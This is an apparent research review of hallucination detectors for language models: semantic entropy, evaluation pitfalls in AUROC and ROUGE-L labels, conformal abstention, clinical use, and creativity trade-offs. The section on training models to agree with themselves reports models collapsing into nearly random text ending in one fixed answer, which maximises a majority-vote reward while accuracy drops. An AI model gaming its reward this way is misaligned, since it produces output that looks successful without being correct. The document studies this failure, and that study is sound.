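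*BEACON* runs Mistral 7B up to 30 times per question and computes 31 features, including semantic entropy, token probabilities, and agreement between answers to the original question and a paraphrase. A classifier built from many small decision trees combines the features into one risk score. *BEACON* reached an AUROC of 0.825 in its best run and averaged 0.812 over five runs. Semantic entropy alone scored 0.595 on the same test.

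Most of that gap may have little to do with detecting errors. *BEACON*'s figure comes from pooling seven datasets, on which the model's error rate ranged from 27% for yes-or-no questions to 85% for multi-step questions. Using each dataset's error rate as the risk score for all its questions, without looking at the answers, would give an AUROC of about 0.78. When the researchers trained and tested the classifier on one dataset at a time, it scored between 0.54 and 0.75, with an average of 0.63. Having less training data could explain some of this drop. *BEACON* also rescales the features separately for each dataset, which makes the datasets harder to tell apart but does not make them identical.

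One of the 31 features, a simpler entropy over clusters, had an AUROC of 0.28 by itself. Reversing the direction of the score gives 0.72, better than any other single score in the test. There is no obvious reason why disagreement between answers should be a sign of truth, so this feature may well reflect differences between datasets instead.

The same problem is more extreme in HalluScan. The models got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, 74% of those from Natural Questions, and 2.5% of those from ARC. Predicting errors from the dataset alone would give a pooled AUROC of 0.91, far above every detector in the comparison. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the AUROC within each dataset before averaging, which makes their comparison the most informative of the three.

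### Why the same method gets different results

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) and *OpenHalDet* both test Llama 3.1 8B on questions from TriviaQA, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers, but their results rank semantic entropy and perplexity in opposite orders. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy scored 0.83 and perplexity 0.79. In *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy scored 0.71 and perplexity 0.91.

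The two studies differ in several ways. *The Illusion of Progress* drew ten samples per question instead of five and counted refusals as hallucinations instead of removing them. Li and colleagues used a RoBERTa model to decide which answers mean the same thing, because the DeBERTa model that others had used did not run on their system. They did not test how much this substitution affected their results, but the large gap in results between studies that cluster with GPT-3.5 and those that use small NLI models is a reason to suspect that it did.

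They also weighted each sample by its likelihood, apparently without correcting for length. If so, the method would barely work on long answers. If two worked solutions to a mathematics problem have log-probabilities of −60 and −70, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second, so the entropy is almost zero even if the solutions contradict each other. This would help explain the 0.53 on GSM8K.

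Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats across samples, so the same detector can give very different results on two question sets if one contains more popular misconceptions than the other.

### Errors in the labels

To compute an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Checking thousands by hand is expensive, so many use an automatic rule. A common one is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), then combines the two:

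ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers often count an answer as correct if its F1 score for word overlap with the reference answer is at least 0.3. If the reference is "KRAS G12C", the wrong answer "KRAS G12D" passes with a score of 0.5 because one of its two words matches. The right answer "Sotorasib is a lung cancer drug that targets a protein called KRAS G12C" contains the whole reference, but it scores only 0.27 and fails because it is 13 words long. With a two-word reference, any answer of 12 or more words fails, whatever it contains.

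In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people checked 200 of Mistral 7B's answers. ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini had each marked as wrong 96% of the answers that the people judged wrong. But the people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two labels conflicted, so both methods would probably do better on ordinary answers.

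Changing the labels changed the results of the detectors, as these averages for Mistral over three question sets show.

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| EigenScore, which compares the samples' hidden states | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The largest single drop was for perplexity on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall because it divides the difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting figure, as is usual, gives 31%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores for semantic entropy and perplexity hardly changed, so ROUGE-L does not inflate every result.

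Bad labels can do two kinds of damage, and Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out the difference. If the labeling errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, they only pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Let *a* be the share of "wrong" labels that are correct, *b* the share of "right" labels that are correct, and *A* the true AUROC. Then

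measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* + *b* − 1)(*A* − 0.5)

When *a* and *b* are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.79 has a measured AUROC of 0.73, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both measured values are too low, but the better detector still scores higher.

The ranking itself can change if the labeling errors and the score have a common cause, such as answer length. ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong, and many risk scores, such as those based on the probability of the whole answer, rise with length. A detector that uses such a score gets credit for flagging long answers that are correct. *The Illusion of Progress* demonstrates this effect by repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers, which adds no information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

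Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labeling answers for correctness, using eight scores, four models and four question sets. The ranking of the scores depended on the labeling method. Answer length alone did about as well as real detectors when the labels were based on word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when a judge model supplied them. The judge models agreed best with the labels that four people gave to 450 of the answers.

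Length may still carry some information about whether an answer is wrong. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of the samples had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral even with GPT-4o-mini's labels, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers in those tests tended to be longer. A developer could easily lose this signal by asking for one-word answers, but any new detector should at least outperform length.

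A judge model can also share a bias with the detector. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model for both, because if the judge marks a wrong answer correct, the detector will probably fail to flag it, and the evaluation will count this as a success. They recommend checking a judge against human labels before using it on a new task. The 0.79 reported for semantic entropy in 2024 did not depend on word overlap, since GPT-4 judged those answers.

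### What a flag is worth

An AUROC describes how well a score ranks answers, but a user sees only whether the system flagged one. To get from one to the other, suppose that the risk scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of wrong answers follow the same distribution shifted up by *d*. Then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. An AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to *d* = 1.14. If the developer accepts false alarms on 10% of the right answers, the threshold is 1.28, and the share of wrong answers above it is 1 − Φ(1.28 − 1.14), or about 44%.

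How many of the flags are right then depends on how often the model is wrong.

| Errors in 1,000 answers | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 133 | 70 | 66% | 167 |
| 120 | 53 | 88 | 38% | 67 |
| 50 | 22 | 95 | 19% | 28 |
| 10 | 4 | 99 | 4% | 6 |

The error rate in the second row is about what Artificial Analysis' figures imply for Claude Fable 5.2 on a deliberately difficult benchmark. On everyday questions, a leading model's error rate is presumably closer to those in the last two rows, where nearly all flagged answers are fine. People who check flags and rarely find an error tend to stop checking.

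Even a better detector would raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. With an AUROC of 0.90 and the same false alarm rate, it would catch 70% of the errors, but with 50 errors in 1,000 answers, only 27% of its flags would be right. Raising the threshold makes the flags more reliable, but the detector then misses more errors. With an AUROC of 0.79 and the same 50 errors, a threshold high enough to make half of the flags right would catch only two or three errors.

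As a model improves, its detector therefore becomes less useful, even if the AUROC stays the same. The AUROC may also fall if better models mostly stop guessing but still make the errors they repeat across samples. Real scores also don't follow normal distributions. Discrete semantic entropy from ten samples takes only a limited set of values, and many answers tie at zero, so there may be no threshold that gives exactly 10% false alarms.

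The right threshold depends on the cost of checking an answer and the cost of missing an error. If a check costs one dollar and always finds the error, and an undetected error costs twenty, it pays to check every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This requires a calibrated score, meaning that about 5% of the answers with a score of 0.05 are wrong. A calibrated score can still rank answers poorly. In HalluScan, semantic entropy after its reversal was the best calibrated of the six methods but one of the worst at ranking. A program that gave all 600 answers the same score of 0.565, the overall error rate, would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose which answers to check.

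### Withholding answers

A system that withholds the answers it flags should be judged by the accuracy of the rest, which Farquhar and colleagues call rejection accuracy. They sort the answers by risk, discard the riskiest and compute the accuracy of those that remain. Repeating this at different cutoffs gives a curve, and the area under it (AURAC) summarizes accuracy across the cutoffs.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. When the answers are ranked from lowest risk to highest, the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong and the other seven are right.

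| Share of answers kept | This detector | Perfect detector | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 88% | 70% |
| 60% | 83% | 100% | 70% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Average | 86% | 92% | 70% |

The average accuracy across the five cutoffs approximates the AURAC. Unlike AUROC, AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time gets an AURAC of about 0.95 even with a random detector, which is higher than the 0.86 in the example. AURACs can therefore be used to compare detectors only on the same model and questions. The prediction rejection ratio corrects for the model's accuracy, and is about 0.73 for the detector in the example.

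In the earlier example with normal distributions, withholding flagged answers improves accuracy but also removes correct answers. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, withholding the 203 flagged answers raises the accuracy of the rest from 70% to 79%. If only 50 are wrong, withholding the 117 flagged answers raises it from 95% to 97%, but 95 of the withheld answers are correct.

A small model can pass a difficult question to a larger one instead of abstaining. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B. They counted a problem as within the model's ability if at least one of five attempts was correct, and measured decision quality by averaging the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate". Semantic entropy from five answers scored 0.75, simple agreement between the five answers 0.78, and the lowest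 token probability in a single answer 0.76.

Reinforcement learning raised the score for the model's own decision, made before it tried the problem, to 0.80. This used about 151 tokens per question and left the model's mathematical ability intact. Training the model to imitate the correct decision labels lowered the decision score to 0.41 and cut its problem-solving performance to 13% of the original level. For this task, clustering answers by meaning had no advantage over simpler signals, probably because the answers to mathematics problems are mostly numbers or short expressions that a program can compare directly.

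### Conformal abstention

A developer may want a limit on the error rate instead of a threshold that happened to work in one test. Conformal methods provide one by setting the threshold with marked examples:

1. The developer collects *n* questions from the same source as the future ones, has the model answer them, and marks each answer right or wrong.
2. For each possible threshold *t*, a program counts the wrong answers with a risk score of *t* or less. These are the errors that users would have seen. Call this number *k*(*t*).
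3. The program picks the highest *t* for which (*k*(*t*) + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most α, the error rate that the developer will accept.
4. From then on, the system answers when the risk score is *t* or less, and abstains otherwise.

With 199 marked questions and α = 0.05, the threshold can let through at most nine wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. The added 1 allows for the possibility that it also lets through a wrong answer to the next question. If the next question comes from the same source as the marked ones, the probability that the system answers it and is wrong is at most 5%.

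This holds for any model and any risk score, even a useless one, because the system can always meet the limit by abstaining more. A better score only reduces how often it has to abstain. Repeated errors also count toward the limit, because answers are marked right or wrong from outside the model, but they can force the system to abstain much more often. In the invented system from the discussion of repeated errors, 10% of all questions get a fixed wrong answer with an entropy of zero, the same as every fact the system knows, so it can meet a 5% limit only by refusing every question.

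The guarantee limits errors per question asked, not per answer given, so a system that answers only 40% of the questions can get up to 12.5% of its answers wrong and still meet the 5% limit. The limit applies to the average over all questions, so the system may do much worse on one subject and better on another. It is also an average over possible sets of marked questions. With 199 marked questions, the true error rate for a given threshold will typically be between about 3.5% and 6.5%. If a judge model did the marking, the guarantee applies to errors as the judge model would mark them.

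Most importantly, the guarantee fails when the questions change. The detector with an AUROC of 0.79 misses 56% of errors at a 10% false alarm rate. If the model gets 9% of the marked questions wrong, about 5% of all questions produce an undetected error. If users then ask harder questions, of which the model gets 30% wrong, that rate rises to 17% with the same detector and threshold. Giving more weight to the marked questions that resemble the new ones can correct for some changes, but this requires knowing how the questions have changed. Replacing the model also voids the guarantee, because the marked answers came from the old one.

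Ordinary thresholds are just as fragile. Cherif chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to the others. Those chosen on TruthfulQA had an average F1 score of 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on ARC. Flagging every answer would give 0.85 and 0.05, so the results mostly reflect how common errors were in each dataset rather than how well the thresholds transferred.

### Use in hospitals

There is little evidence that hospitals use these scores, although medicine is an obvious place for a system that abstains when it is unsure. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describe semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows" and recommend sending low-confidence answers to a clinician. But they name no hospital that uses semantic entropy for either purpose, and the evidence they cite for it comes from question-answering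 tests. They found that hospitals mostly used language models in supervised pilots, that most reported results came from vendors, and that large clinical trials of methods for reducing hallucinations were still lacking.

Errors in clinical summaries suggest that semantic entropy would detect only some of the problems that matter. When GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency visits, 42% of the summaries contained hallucinations, such as follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged. The patient's record is available in such cases, so checking the summary against it is a more direct test than asking the model again, as semantic entropy does. Clinically relevant information was missing from 47% of the summaries, including some of those with hallucinations. Neither semantic entropy nor a check against the record would catch these omissions, because both score only the claims that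 the text makes.

Artsi and colleagues report that hospitals are starting to run new models in the background, where the software logs the output without showing it to anyone. A hospital could test these detectors in the same way, by logging their risk scores and having clinicians mark a sample of the answers, including some with low scores. The hospital would then learn how common errors are on its own questions and how many of the flags are correct before any doctor has to rely on them. It would have to repeat the test often, because new versions of these models appear every few weeks.

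## Effects of coherence scores on exploratory generation

In exploratory generation, the user wants novelty or variety, as when a researcher asks a model for new hypotheses. If a hospital's software withholds a doubtful answer, a doctor can usually find the fact elsewhere. The researcher has more to lose, because an idea that appears in only one answer out of ten may be the best of them. How much a coherence score narrows the results depends mainly on how the developer uses it.

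### Four uses of the same score

Suppose a scientist asks a model ten times why some lung tumors stop responding to sotorasib, and six times it proposes that KRAS mutates again and the drug no longer binds. Twice it proposes that the cells start relying on a different growth signal, once that they turn into another type of cell, and once that bacteria in the tumor break down the drug. A program groups the answers by meaning and gives each a risk score of one minus the fraction of answers in its group. The KRAS hypothesis scores 0.4, the growth signal hypothesis 0.8, and the other two 0.9 each.

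This score measures how often the model proposes an idea. That frequency is decent evidence of whether an answer is right when the question has one known answer, but for an open research question, a high risk score may only mean that few people have written about the idea.

A developer can show the score beside each answer without changing what the model writes. The scientist then sees all ten answers, but may read a score of 0.9 as "probably false" and skip the one about bacteria.

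Withholding answers at a threshold of 0.85 narrows the output further by hiding the hypotheses about cell type and bacteria, which leaves eight answers that contain only two ideas. The model still wrote the hidden answers, so a developer can recover them by raising the threshold.

A program can also use the score to choose among candidates. Suppose it draws ten answers for each request and shows one from the largest group. Over many requests, the KRAS hypothesis would appear in about 92% of the replies instead of 60%, and the bacteria hypothesis in about 1% instead of 10%. The model's probabilities don't change, but the system's output becomes much less varied. Making the model revise each draft until it agrees with the other samples has a similar effect.

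Training on agreement changes the model itself. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the KRAS hypothesis by 1.5 and reduces the probabilities of the others proportionally. After ten rounds, the KRAS hypothesis has a probability of 98.9%, and the chance that ten answers include the bacteria hypothesis falls from 65% to 3%. Changing the threshold can't restore the bacteria hypothesis because the model now rarely generates it.

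| Use of the score | What changes | Can a developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Only what the reader sees beside each answer | Yes, by removing the marks |
| Withholding | Which answers the reader sees | Yes, by raising the threshold |
| Choosing or rewriting | What the system produces | Yes, by turning the step off |
| Rewarding agreement in training | What the model is likely to write | Only by going back to the earlier model or retraining |

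A faithfulness score that checks whether the literature entails an answer should mark a new hypothesis as unsupported, because no published paper supports it. A program that rewrote answers until they passed this check would replace new hypotheses with ones that published papers already support.

### Whether confabulation is worth keeping

Some researchers think that developers should not try to remove all invented content. Sui and colleagues call the usual view "normative" because it holds that every hallucination is a harm to be reduced. They argue that people also fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible stories, which helps them make sense of events and communicate. Preventing a model from doing this might remove a useful ability along with a fault.

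"Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations" lists uses where invention could help, such as designing new proteins, inspiring fiction, and finding legal analogies. It also cites research in which stories persuaded people better than structured arguments did, particularly about health care. The paper measures how story-like hallucinated text is, and the results only weakly support its case for invention. But the case doesn't depend on them, because some work, such as writing fiction, requires invention.

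Readers must know which claims are invented. A laboratory can make and test a proposed protein, and readers of a novel know its characters are fictional. A lawyer may find an analogy useful even if no one has used it before, but an invented court case in the same paragraph can ruin the argument. The research on persuasion also gives reason for caution, because a false story about a treatment does more damage if patients find it convincing.

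These positions are compatible if the system separates conjecture from fact. In the bacteria hypothesis, the proposed explanation is supposed to be new. But if the model adds that a 2019 trial found such bacteria in 40% of patients, the scientist needs to know whether the trial exists. A score for the whole answer mixes the conjecture with the factual claim, so marking individual claims works best here. The system would still need another way to tell which claims are meant as facts, because disagreement between samples alone can't distinguish a fabricated trial from an unusual idea.

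### Hallucination-reduction methods on creative tasks

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected methods that reduce hallucination to make models less creative. They tested three:

- In chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them, and revises the draft.
- In decoding by contrasting layers, a program compares the next-token predictions of a late layer of the network with those of an early one and favors tokens that gain probability in between.
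- In retrieval, a search program adds relevant documents to the prompt.

One test used 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions and up to five added restrictions. A language model listed the techniques in each new solution, and the divergent creativity score was the share of those techniques that no human solution had used. A program with four techniques, one of them new, would score 0.25. The other test used story prompts with 7 to 39 requirements and measured how rarely a story repeated its phrases. The table gives changes relative to the same model without the method, so a gain of 12.5% would raise a score of 0.25 to about 0.28.

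| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-verification | About 2% to 4% higher for two models, up to 12.5% for the smallest; −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | 2% to 8% higher |
| Contrasting layers | Mostly 0.5% to 2.5% lower | 2% to 8% lower |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3% | Not tested |

The peak of 12.5% came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and most other effects were small. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that retrieval had no effect, but with retrieval Llama 8B never rose above its baseline and fell by up to 5%. Contrasting layers caused a smaller drop in the same model on the same problems. The researchers suspect that the retrieved documents were a poor match, because the problems were written as little stories and the documents were mostly technical.

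None of the methods changed convergent creativity much, which for the programs meant passing the tests within the restrictions. The gain from chain-of-verification therefore did not come with a large drop in working programs. The cause of the gain is unclear. Questions may lead a model to consider other approaches, as Banerjee and colleagues think, but a second attempt at the problem might alone have introduced new techniques.

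They offer a more specific explanation for the effect of contrasting layers. The method subtracts the predictions of an early layer, and simple classifiers could predict creative solutions better from early layers than from late ones. When they instead amplified the layers most closely linked to creativity and suppressed those least linked to it, divergent scores rose in Llama and Qwen models without a loss in convergent scores.

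Chain-of-verification is the closest of the three to a coherence score because the model compares a draft with its own answers to related questions. But it produces no score, and the tests did not measure the kind of variety in the sotorasib example. A program can contain a technique that no person used, and a story can avoid repeating phrases, even if the model would write nearly the same thing every time. Banerjee and colleagues also describe both tasks as only proxies for real scientific hypotheses.

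### Creativity and errors inside the model

A trade-off might also exist inside the network, whatever method a developer uses. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for one in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had each model write stories from 50 sets of three words, once with instructions to be unconventional and once to be straightforward. They subtracted the average hidden state of the straightforward stories from that of the unconventional ones to get a "creativity direction". They computed a "hallucination direction" the same way, from wrong and right answers to 500 trivia questions.

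The cosine between the two directions was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. Unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0. As a control, Glazer and colleagues measured a direction for positive and negative sentiment in movie reviews. Its cosines with the two directions were close to 0 in Llama (−0.07 and −0.13) but not in Qwen (−0.46 and −0.39). Traits with no obvious connection can therefore have a sizable cosine in Qwen, which makes 0.74 weaker evidence that the two directions are related.

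Steering gives stronger evidence. It adds or subtracts a multiple of the creativity direction in the hidden state at every token. The table compares the two strongest settings with the unsteered models, with accuracy measured on TriviaQA.

| Steering | Llama, accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from creativity | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
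| None | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| Toward creativity | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Adding almost anything to a network's hidden states can make it less accurate, so the last row alone is weak evidence. The accuracy gain in the first row is harder to explain this way. Steering Qwen toward creativity lowered its accuracy by 11 points but raised surprise by only 5%. Some of the milder settings that steered toward creativity even had lower surprise scores than the unsteered model.

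"Surprise" is the average distance in meaning between consecutive sentences of a story, so it is roughly the inverse of Foltz's coherence score, which averages their similarity. In effect, Glazer and colleagues found that the same change made stories flow less smoothly and trivia answers less accurate. This doesn't mean a coherence score would find the wrong answers, since the stories and the answers are different texts and the answers were only a word or a short phrase.

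They also switched off small parts of the network by replacing each part's contribution with its average. Several of the parts that most reduced creativity when switched off also raised factual accuracy, by more than nearly all of 200 randomly chosen parts did. The effects of steering partly carried over to other tasks. With creativity steering, Llama's score rose from 19.3 to 28.6 on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, but its score hardly changed on a test of naming unrelated words.

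Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off "structural", which is a strong word for results from two fairly small models. They did not test scientific ideas or use a coherence score to filter, choose or reward anything. Evidence on those uses has to come from training, where researchers have used agreement between answers as the goal.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning makes answers that earn a reward more probable. The reward usually comes from a correct solution or a human judgment, which are expensive or unavailable for hard problems. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. For each problem, the model writes 64 answers, and the most common final answer becomes the label. An answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0.

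This worked surprisingly well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four tests, though it fell slightly on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. After training, a smaller model's individual answers were on average over 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been before, so it did more than learn to repeat its original majority answers.

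At first the majority label was right for only 37% of the examination problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain this with "lucky hits". For example, if the right answer is 12 and ten samples contain 7 three times, 12 once, and six other numbers once each, the label is 7. The six other numbers are also wrong answers, so they correctly get 0, and six of the ten rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

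That figure makes the method look better than it is. On this problem, only the three wrong answers get a positive reward, so training still pushes the model toward 7. The improvement must come from problems on which the majority is right and from habits that carry over between problems. One such habit may be finishing the answer within the token limit. Before training, a smaller Qwen model got 26% of the easiest problems in one collection right but 33% of the second-hardest group, which is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical ability. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71% were right.

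Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, made semantic entropy the training objective. Their method, EMPO, groups the sampled answers by meaning and rewards each answer with its group's share of the samples. For the sotorasib hypotheses, the rewards would be 0.6 for each KRAS answer, 0.2 for each growth signal answer, and 0.1 for each of the other two. The training algorithm reinforces answers whose reward is above the average, here 0.42, and discourages those below it, so it would reinforce only the KRAS hypothesis.

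EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests from 30.7% to 48.1%, while training with correct answers raised it to 46.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, EMPO raised the accuracy of a general 7-billion-parameter model from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% for training with correct answers. To reduce the risk of rewarding confident mistakes, EMPO skips questions on which semantic entropy is very high or very low. It therefore neither strengthens nor corrects errors that the model already repeats in every sample.

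The gain applies to users who want one answer. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of *k* answers was right (pass@*k*). The model trained with EMPO scored higher for small *k*, but with tens or hundreds of answers the model without this training caught up and sometimes overtook it. They conclude that the training mostly made the model better at selecting among solutions it could already find. Someone exploring a problem with many samples would therefore gain little from the training.

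### From early gains to collapse

A model can get the maximum reward for agreement by giving the same answer to everything. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) reports this happening with a majority-vote reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first improved about as fast as it did with a reward based on correct answers, and its best accuracy was roughly double that of the original model. On a difficult set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped.

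The model's output was nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Cross-sample consistency was close to perfect, so semantic entropy could no longer separate wrong answers from right ones. Training on agreement thus stops agreement from being evidence of correctness, which was the reason for rewarding it.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they could locate using correct answers for 1% of the problems. The second was to take the majority labels from the original model and never update them. This worked about as well as updating the labels and avoided the instability. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by the size of the majority, without knowing the answers. The model then kept improving through three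 passes over the data.

Training on just 30 examination problems did not lower accuracy, but the model still ended up giving a single answer to nearly every problem. Accuracy can therefore stay stable even when the model's answers lose almost all their variety.

Several later methods try to make the labels more trustworthy. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if agreement is strong and separately teaches the model which answers to avoid. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes its reward from a second view of the data, so that the reward doesn't depend only on the current model's assessment of its own output. A strict majority rule helps when votes are scattered but not when most samples share the same mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses that case by checking answers with outside tools before counting them, since a popular wrong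 answer otherwise gains votes in every round.

Another approach is to pay the model for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how large such a bonus must be. If *N* of the *G* answers in a group are the same, each of them gets an extra

bonus = *c* × ln(*G*/*N*)

where the developer sets *c*. Suppose seven of eight answers agree and one differs. The odd answer gets *c* ln 8 and the others get *c* ln(8/7) plus 1 for matching the majority. The odd answer comes out ahead if *c* ln 7 is greater than 1, so *c* must exceed 0.514. In their runs, the model stopped collapsing somewhere between 0.45 and 0.6, as the formula predicts. The required value is two to three times larger if the bonus enters the calculation after the training algorithm has rescaled the rewards, so a setting that works in one program can fail in another.

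They tested the bonus with a small Qwen model on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, at least 95% of the samples gave the same answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they counted. With a bonus of 0.6, this happened on at most 2%. The last column below gives the accuracy when a separate model, trained to rate solution steps, picked one of 32 answers.

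| Model | One answer | Best of 32, chosen by a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.354 | 0.603 |
| Trained on the majority vote | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| Trained on the vote with a bonus | 0.365 | 0.569 |

With the bonus, at least one of 32 answers was right for 71% of the problems, compared with 56% without it. But the bonus removed nearly all the improvement in single answers, and the untrained model beat both when a checker was available. These results come from only one small model and an unusual set of problems, but they are the clearest sign in these experiments that a system designed to explore should not reward agreement at all if something else can check the results.

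Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model of training on one problem, that a bonus which treats all answers alike never changes which answers are more common than others. A wrong answer that starts out as the most common stays the most common, though the bonus keeps the right answer available for someone else to find.

### How alike open-ended answers already are

Language models show limited variety even without a coherence score. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues named this the "Artificial Hivemind". *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tendency to give similar responses to open-ended questions and uses Jiang's measures, which compare responses within one model and between models.

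One test asks models for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Across six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each model's ten most common words made up an average of 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words for each of the three model families tested (Llama, Qwen and Phi). Two models that propose the same hypothesis may therefore agree only because of shared tendencies.

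CreativityNeuro tries to restore variety by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The method runs the model on pairs of instructions such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". It estimates how much each weight matters for each kind of instruction by multiplying the weight's size by the strength of the signal that passes through it. It then slightly enlarges the weights that rank high for the creative instructions but not for the precise ones. This requires no example answers or further training.

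The ten most common words fell from 25.5% to about 15% of the output. In a study with 720 people, raters found the changed models' ideas for using everyday objects on average 0.36 standard deviations more original and 0.43 more surprising, but also less useful. In a task that asked for game-show challenges, the similarity of responses fell by only about 6%, both within and between models.

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by 3.1 points. Schapiro and colleagues then tried leaving the weights they had estimated to matter for MMLU unchanged, but accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They take this as evidence that creative and factual abilities depend on the same weights, but acknowledge that their method of estimating importance may be flawed. The second explanation is plausible, because a good estimate should have protected at least some of the accuracy. Still, their result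 is consistent with that of Glazer and colleagues, who used a different method.

### Generating widely and checking afterwards

If one setting cannot make a model both inventive and accurate, a developer can use two steps. Schapiro and colleagues recommend separating generation from selection, using different prompts or agents. The model first writes many candidates with no penalty for rarity, and a separate check then filters them.

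The tools that compute semantic entropy can help with the first step if a developer uses them differently. Grouping the ten sotorasib answers by meaning gives four hypotheses. A program can show the scientist one answer from each group, which leaves out five repetitions of the KRAS idea without dropping any hypothesis. It can still report that six of the ten answers contained that idea. This count measures how often the model generates the idea, and the scientist can decide how much weight to give it.

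The second step needs a very reliable check. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and the check always accepts it but also accepts 5% of the bad ones. About 51 candidates pass, and 50 of them are bad. If the check accepts only one bad candidate in 10,000, the good candidate usually passes alone. Generating more candidates is useful only if false acceptances stay rare.

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. In 2026, AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The result of the check doesn't depend on how often the model proposed an argument or how strange the argument looks. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they wanted to solve.

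Only an experiment can show whether the bacteria break down the drug, but a checker can test the facts that the hypothesis relies on. It can search for the 2019 trial, compare the claimed 40% with the published result, and ask the model several times whether lung tumors contain such bacteria. If the trial does not exist, the scientist has less reason to believe the hypothesis but can still test it.
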